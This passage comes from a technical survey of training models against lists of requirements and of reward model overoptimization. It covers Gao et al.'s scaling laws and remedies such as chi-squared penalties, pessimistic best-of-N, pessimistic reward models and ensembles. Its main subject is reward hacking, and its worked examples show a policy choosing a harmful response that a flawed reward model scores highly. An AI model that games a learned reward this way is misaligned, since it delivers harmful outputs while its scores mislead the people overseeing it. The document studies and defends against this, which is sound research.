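Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for training a model on a list of requirements. Minimizing the average loss doesn't work in general, as an example with two requirements and a threshold of 0.5 for each shows:

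| Model | Loss on the first requirement | Loss on the second requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A or B, chosen by coin toss | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only model C meets both requirements, but A and B have lower average losses. Their method, proxy-boosting, gives each requirement a weight, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss.
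2. Test it on one or more fresh examples of every requirement.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where v is the observed loss minus the threshold and η sets the speed, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

If the first round produces model A, the weight of the second requirement rises, and a later round produces model B. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it is used. In the example, an equal mixture of A and B meets both requirements on average.

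The proof needs two assumptions. Some single model in the class must meet practically every requirement in the population with slack γ, and each training run must come within ξ of the lowest possible weighted loss, where ξ is smaller than γ. Let ρ = γ − ξ. Every trained model is then below the thresholds by at least ρ on the weighted average. A requirement that the models kept violating would acquire an enormous weight and eventually dominate that average, which contradicts the assumption. For n training requirements, a guarantee that the mixture meets all of them with slack ρ/4 takes

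(32/ρ²) ln((n + 1)/δ)

rounds, even with just one fresh example per requirement in each round. For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 24,355 rounds. Each round is a full training run, so for a large neural network the guarantee is out of reach unless far fewer rounds are enough in practice.

The first assumption is a form of realizability, so this half of the theory is not agnostic. If one requirement limits answers to under 50 words and another calls for a full list of side effects, there may be no model that meets both, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The mixture also satisfies the requirements only on average over its random choices. Suppose model A stops for pedestrians but runs red lights, and model B stops at red lights but not for pedestrians. A car that chooses between them by coin toss before each trip is dangerous on every trip, even though its average losses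 are within both thresholds.

The theorem covers only the training requirements. In a simple case, the first section's argument for realizable classes extends to unseen requirements, with requirements in place of examples. Suppose the class has 1,000 models, one of them meets every requirement, and the learner can measure average losses exactly. Then, with 95% confidence, a model that meets 100 randomly drawn requirements will violate at most 10% of the population they were drawn from. By the same formula, a network with a billion 32-bit parameters would need about 220 billion requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the number of requirements a practical learner needs to be the main unsolved question in their framework.

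### Requirements that nobody writes

All these guarantees depend on the population T. The assistant that buys train tickets could pass thousands of tests on speed, price, comfort and refunds. But if the people writing the requirements never think of step-free access, that requirement has probability zero in T, and the assistant can violate it every time without affecting the misalignment gap. Held-out requirements come from the same source as the training requirements, so testing on them doesn't reveal the omission either. The result may be worse than neglect. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent under pressure to meet the listed requirements can take resources from whatever is missing.

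A requirement can also be in the population and still barely affect the average score. Suppose T contains 1,000 equally likely requirements, and the model fails one of them completely, with catastrophic results. This adds at most 0.001 to the average score, which is too small to detect in an estimate with an error of 0.1. The pass-or-fail test with 60 draws has a 94% chance of never selecting that requirement. Setting ε just below 0.001 would cover it, but would take about 6,000 requirements and 210,000 examples. Testing the requirement separately every time would take far less work, but the developer has to know in advance that it is critical.

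The same limit applies in control theory when engineers design a system to satisfy a random sample of constraints. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), this approach gives a PAC-style bound on the probability of violating a new constraint but can't exclude rare, critical violations.

Averaging can hide failures within a single requirement too. Suppose a chatbot may give wrong answers to at most 5% of users and rude answers to at most 5%. Half of its users write in French and half in German. If 10% of the French speakers get wrong answers and 10% of the German speakers get rude ones, the chatbot meets both requirements overall, but neither group gets the service that the requirements describe. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) therefore imposes each requirement on practically every example instead of on the average. This standard is much stricter, and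 according to the paper, the solution may be highly sensitive to low-probability situations, about which a sample contains little information. The standard also doesn't cover situations that the data distribution leaves out.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state most of these limits themselves. They write that the framework "does not solve alignment in full" and that every guarantee is relative to the chosen population. They also warn that a large collection may consist mostly of near-duplicates. If 990 of 1,000 requirements are variations on politeness, a model can satisfy 99% of the requirements by being polite.

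Few teams could write thousands of requirements by hand, so one proposal is to have an AI agent generate them and search for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail. But the generator may overlook the same requirements as the model it tests. Adapting to the model's failures might help it find more of the gaps, but its requirements would no longer be independent draws from a fixed population, which the validation theorems assume.

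## What happens when language models are optimized against learned rewards

To tell whether a policy has gone wrong by optimizing a learned reward, researchers need to know the true reward. If it comes from human judgements, they have to pay for thousands of new ones at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgements, then optimized the policy against a proxy. Because the gold model's score defined the true reward, they could check the policy's true reward as often as they liked.

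### The gold score rises and then falls

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues then optimized the policy against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

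In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000. These formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimization and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing those results.

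Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the second formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

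As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the design measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. A gold model trained on the students' comparisons about the grant would itself score the wrong answer higher, so a policy that gave this answer would look perfect.

### Noise alone does not explain the fall

A reward model can be inaccurate without causing a decline in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting more strongly for high scores never hurts if the model's scores are off by the same constant everywhere.

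Independent noise does not have to make the gold score decline either. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that a response scoring 2 points above average on the proxy then scores, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. The proxy overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but the expected gold score keeps rising as the proxy score rises.

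The gold score falls only if serious overestimates are common among the responses with the highest proxy scores. Gao and colleagues think this happens when optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

A small example reproduces the whole curve. Suppose the reference policy writes a good response 5% of the time, an ordinary one 94.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The reward model is exactly right about the first two but gives the harmful response a score of 1. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

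| N | Learned reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At N = 64, nearly every sample contains a good response and only 6% contain the harmful one. At N = 1,024, the harmful response appears in 64% of samples, and the reward model picks it whenever it is present.

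How the true reward changes as a proxy is optimized depends on the proxy's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward. Under other conditions, the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

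Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A learner has M comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy. They prove that its expected gain in true reward is at most

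σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt.

The second term arises because the learner has evidence only about responses that appear in its comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. At best, the learner picks the best of those 2pM, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

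To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. The peak gain in gold score was nearly linear in √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The result held when random choices reversed about a third of the labels.

For the smallest proxy, ln M fits about as well as √(ln M), so the experiment shows that returns diminish very quickly, but the exact formula remains in some doubt. The explanation is less certain than the fit, because in the model a comparison carries no information about any response outside the data, while the tests used prompts outside the training data, where a proxy has to generalize.

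### Accurate judges can train worse policies

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it agrees with the raters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) measured how well accuracy predicts the quality of a policy trained against the reward model. The reward models, or judges, were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two short stories and named the better one. Some reasoned in writing first, and others answered directly. The judges learned from a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which had learned from Reddit votes. Each judge then trained a policy by comparing new pairs of the policy's own stories throughout training.

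The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The average gap over all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In a separate test, further training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the more accurate version produced a worse policy.

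Policies also lost more of their gains under the reasoning judges, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 under the direct judges. In one run the rating fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 reached by a policy whose judge was of the same kind but had no special training.

These results are good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can rank reward models in the wrong order, but weak evidence that direct judges lead to better stories. The gold model also answers directly, so it may share the direct judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different large model to compare the best policies, it chose the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highly rated policy began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning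 may not be the cause of the difference in results.

The judge's size mattered more reliably, at least for direct judges. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, shows a similar limit to what accuracy can predict. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. Poor coverage is a plausible reason, because such a reward model must score responses unlike those it was trained on.

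Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reviews evidence that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models. In an extreme case, a reward model with perfect accuracy could score the better response in each pair only 0.001 higher. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.1, training on it would raise the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by only 1%.

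### Why the KL penalty can be too weak

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimization. In the example with the harmful response, it gives these results:

| τ | Good response | Harmful response | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 71% | 4% | 0.77 |
| 0.07 | 87% | 7% | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 75% | 0.23 |

The harmful response scores only 0.1 higher than the good one, but at τ = 0.02 the policy's exponential weighting multiplies its odds against the good response by 148, which more than makes up for its rarity. A developer who sets τ a little too low can therefore lose nearly everything, and the right τ depends on errors the developer doesn't know about.

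Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A stronger penalty doesn't always help. When Raychev and colleagues varied its strength, the weakest setting gave the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122, compared with about 378 for the strongest. Divergence is a poor measure of risk because a policy can also move far from the reference policy in harmless ways. Beginning every answer with a polite phrase that the reference policy used 1% of the time adds 4.6 to the KL divergence, while always giving the harmful response adds 6.9.

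### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimization is unavoidable when the data are incomplete, or whether the usual algorithms make poor use of the data. They argue that the algorithms are often at fault and replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Up to the scaling of β, the objective is

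E[f(x, a)] − (β/2) · E[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)],

where f is the learned reward, π₀ is the reference policy and both averages are over responses from the new policy π. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by (f − λ)/β if f is above a cut-off λ, and never gives responses below it. The cut-off makes the probabilities sum to one.

The factor now grows in proportion to how far the score exceeds the cut-off, not exponentially. With β = 0.02, the cut-off in the example is 0.51. The policy gives the good response 97.5% of the time and the harmful one 2.5%, so the true reward is 0.88. If β is ten times smaller, the true reward is still 0.84. But it falls to zero if β is 0.0001 or less, so the developer still has to choose β sensibly.

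Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the penalty without a separate reward model. When a policy is trained with a KL penalty, the reward it is optimal for equals β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, and DPO fits this expression to the comparisons. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z is π/π₀, and limits the size of the resulting differences. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 1 higher than another whose probability hasn't changed, the better response becomes 22,000 times as likely as before under DPO and about 9 times as likely under χPO.

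Like other pessimistic methods, χPO has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage. The amount of data it needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on the worst-covered policy in the class. Because the data cover the reference policy perfectly, χPO is also never much worse than the reference policy. Adding an imitation term to DPO, a popular alternative, does not provide this guarantee in general.

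The guarantee still needs a different form of realizability. Since χPO represents rewards through policies, its policy class has to contain the policy that maximizes the true reward minus the penalty. People's choices also have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee based on single-policy coverage is impossible for general preferences, where the aim is a policy that no other policy beats. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover populations with conflicting preferences, such as the students in the grant example.

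### Choosing from many responses without taking the worst

Best-of-N has no penalty, so N has to do two jobs. It must be large enough for the sample to include a good response and small enough to avoid the reward model's worst mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a regret bound that shows the conflict. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is proportional to

C · ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N,

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C is the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison, averaged over that policy's responses. The first term falls as N grows, and the second rises.

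Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N has a regret of (Cε²)^(1/3) with the best choice of N, while the best possible guarantee for any method is √(Cε²). For C = 10 and a mean squared error ε² of 0.0001, these are 0.1 and 0.03. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also proves that no choice of N achieves the lower regret in general. Best-of-N can achieve it if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy.

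The paper's corrected procedure, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty when selecting a response. It uses one batch of responses to estimate the cut-off λ. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, and returns the first one it accepts.

In the example with β = 0.02, the corrected procedure never accepts an ordinary response, accepts a good one with probability 80%, and always accepts a harmful one. Good responses are 50 times as common as harmful ones, so the first response it accepts is nearly always good. Best-of-N compares all the responses in the batch and picks the harmful one if it appears. A larger batch makes that more likely, but it does not make the corrected procedure more likely to accept the harmful response first.

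The regret guarantee matches the best possible rate and does not deteriorate as N grows. It doesn't require the true reward to be in any class, since it depends only on the reward model's mean squared error. But to achieve the best rate, the developer has to choose β using this error and the coverage, and usually neither is known. On grade-school mathematics questions, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the corrected procedure's accuracy did not fall. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the test didn't rely on human judges or a gold model.

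A simpler remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As N grew, ordinary best-of-N increasingly chose actions with inflated scores. At N = 75, soft selection helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the right amount of selection, and reports clear gains over standard best-of-N with little extra computation.

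### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Pessimism can also go into the reward model itself, so that the policy can then optimize it without a penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and train it further with a method called PET. It looks for the reward function r that minimizes

[value of the best-of-N policy under r] − [value of the reference policy under r] + β · [prediction loss on the comparisons].

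The first two terms lower the scores of the responses the reward model currently ranks highest. The third keeps the reward model consistent with the data. In the running example, only about one random pair in 500 contains the harmful response, so PET can lower that response's score with almost no loss in the reward model's predictive accuracy. About one pair in ten compares a good response with a worse one, so lowering the good response's score would contradict much more of the data.

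This trains a policy and a reward model against each other, which is often unstable. Xu and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only best-of-N policies. No best-of-N policy scores higher under r than the one that selects with r itself, so the method can find the best policy for r by sampling N responses and picking the one with the highest reward under r.

They prove that best-of-N selection with the resulting reward performs about as well as selection with any other reward function, provided the data cover the policy that function produces. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, since otherwise even the lowest score that fits the data could be too high.

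On a standard task of summarizing Reddit posts, PET raised the share of best-of-N summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%, still less than half. Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the pessimistic reward. This policy moved far from the reference policy but generally did as well as or better than policies trained with DPO and χPO, which supports the view that a large KL divergence from the reference isn't harmful in itself. On a second task, which used film reviews and had the true reward available as a function, PET scored well above the alternatives.

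### Ensembles and reward uncertainty

Another way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. The usual ways to combine their scores are to take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity and let an imaginary adversary shift its distribution downward, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original distribution. The worst case is an effective reward of

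−β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

A large β penalizes shifts heavily, so the formula's value is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the value is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0:

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
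| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The variance rule is a good approximation when β is large. At β = 0.1 it gives a lower score than every reward model in the ensemble, which is more pessimistic than the evidence justifies. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% for an ensemble of five.

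They suggest setting β to the strength of the KL penalty, so that the developer has one less number to tune. They derive the method mathematically but give no experiments or bound on regret, and it works only if the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they might be. The true reward doesn't have to match any one reward model, but the adversary is limited to scores to which the ensemble gives some probability.

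Experiments with ensembles have had mixed results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews work in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimization, particularly with noisy labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimization but do not eliminate it, and instead applies pessimism to best-of-N selection with a single reward model.

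One reason is that the members of an ensemble tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten reward models give the harmful response a score of 1, the variance is zero and the effective reward is 1 for every β. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all its members had started from the same language model. Using the disagreement to decide which comparisons to collect next worked no better than choosing at random.
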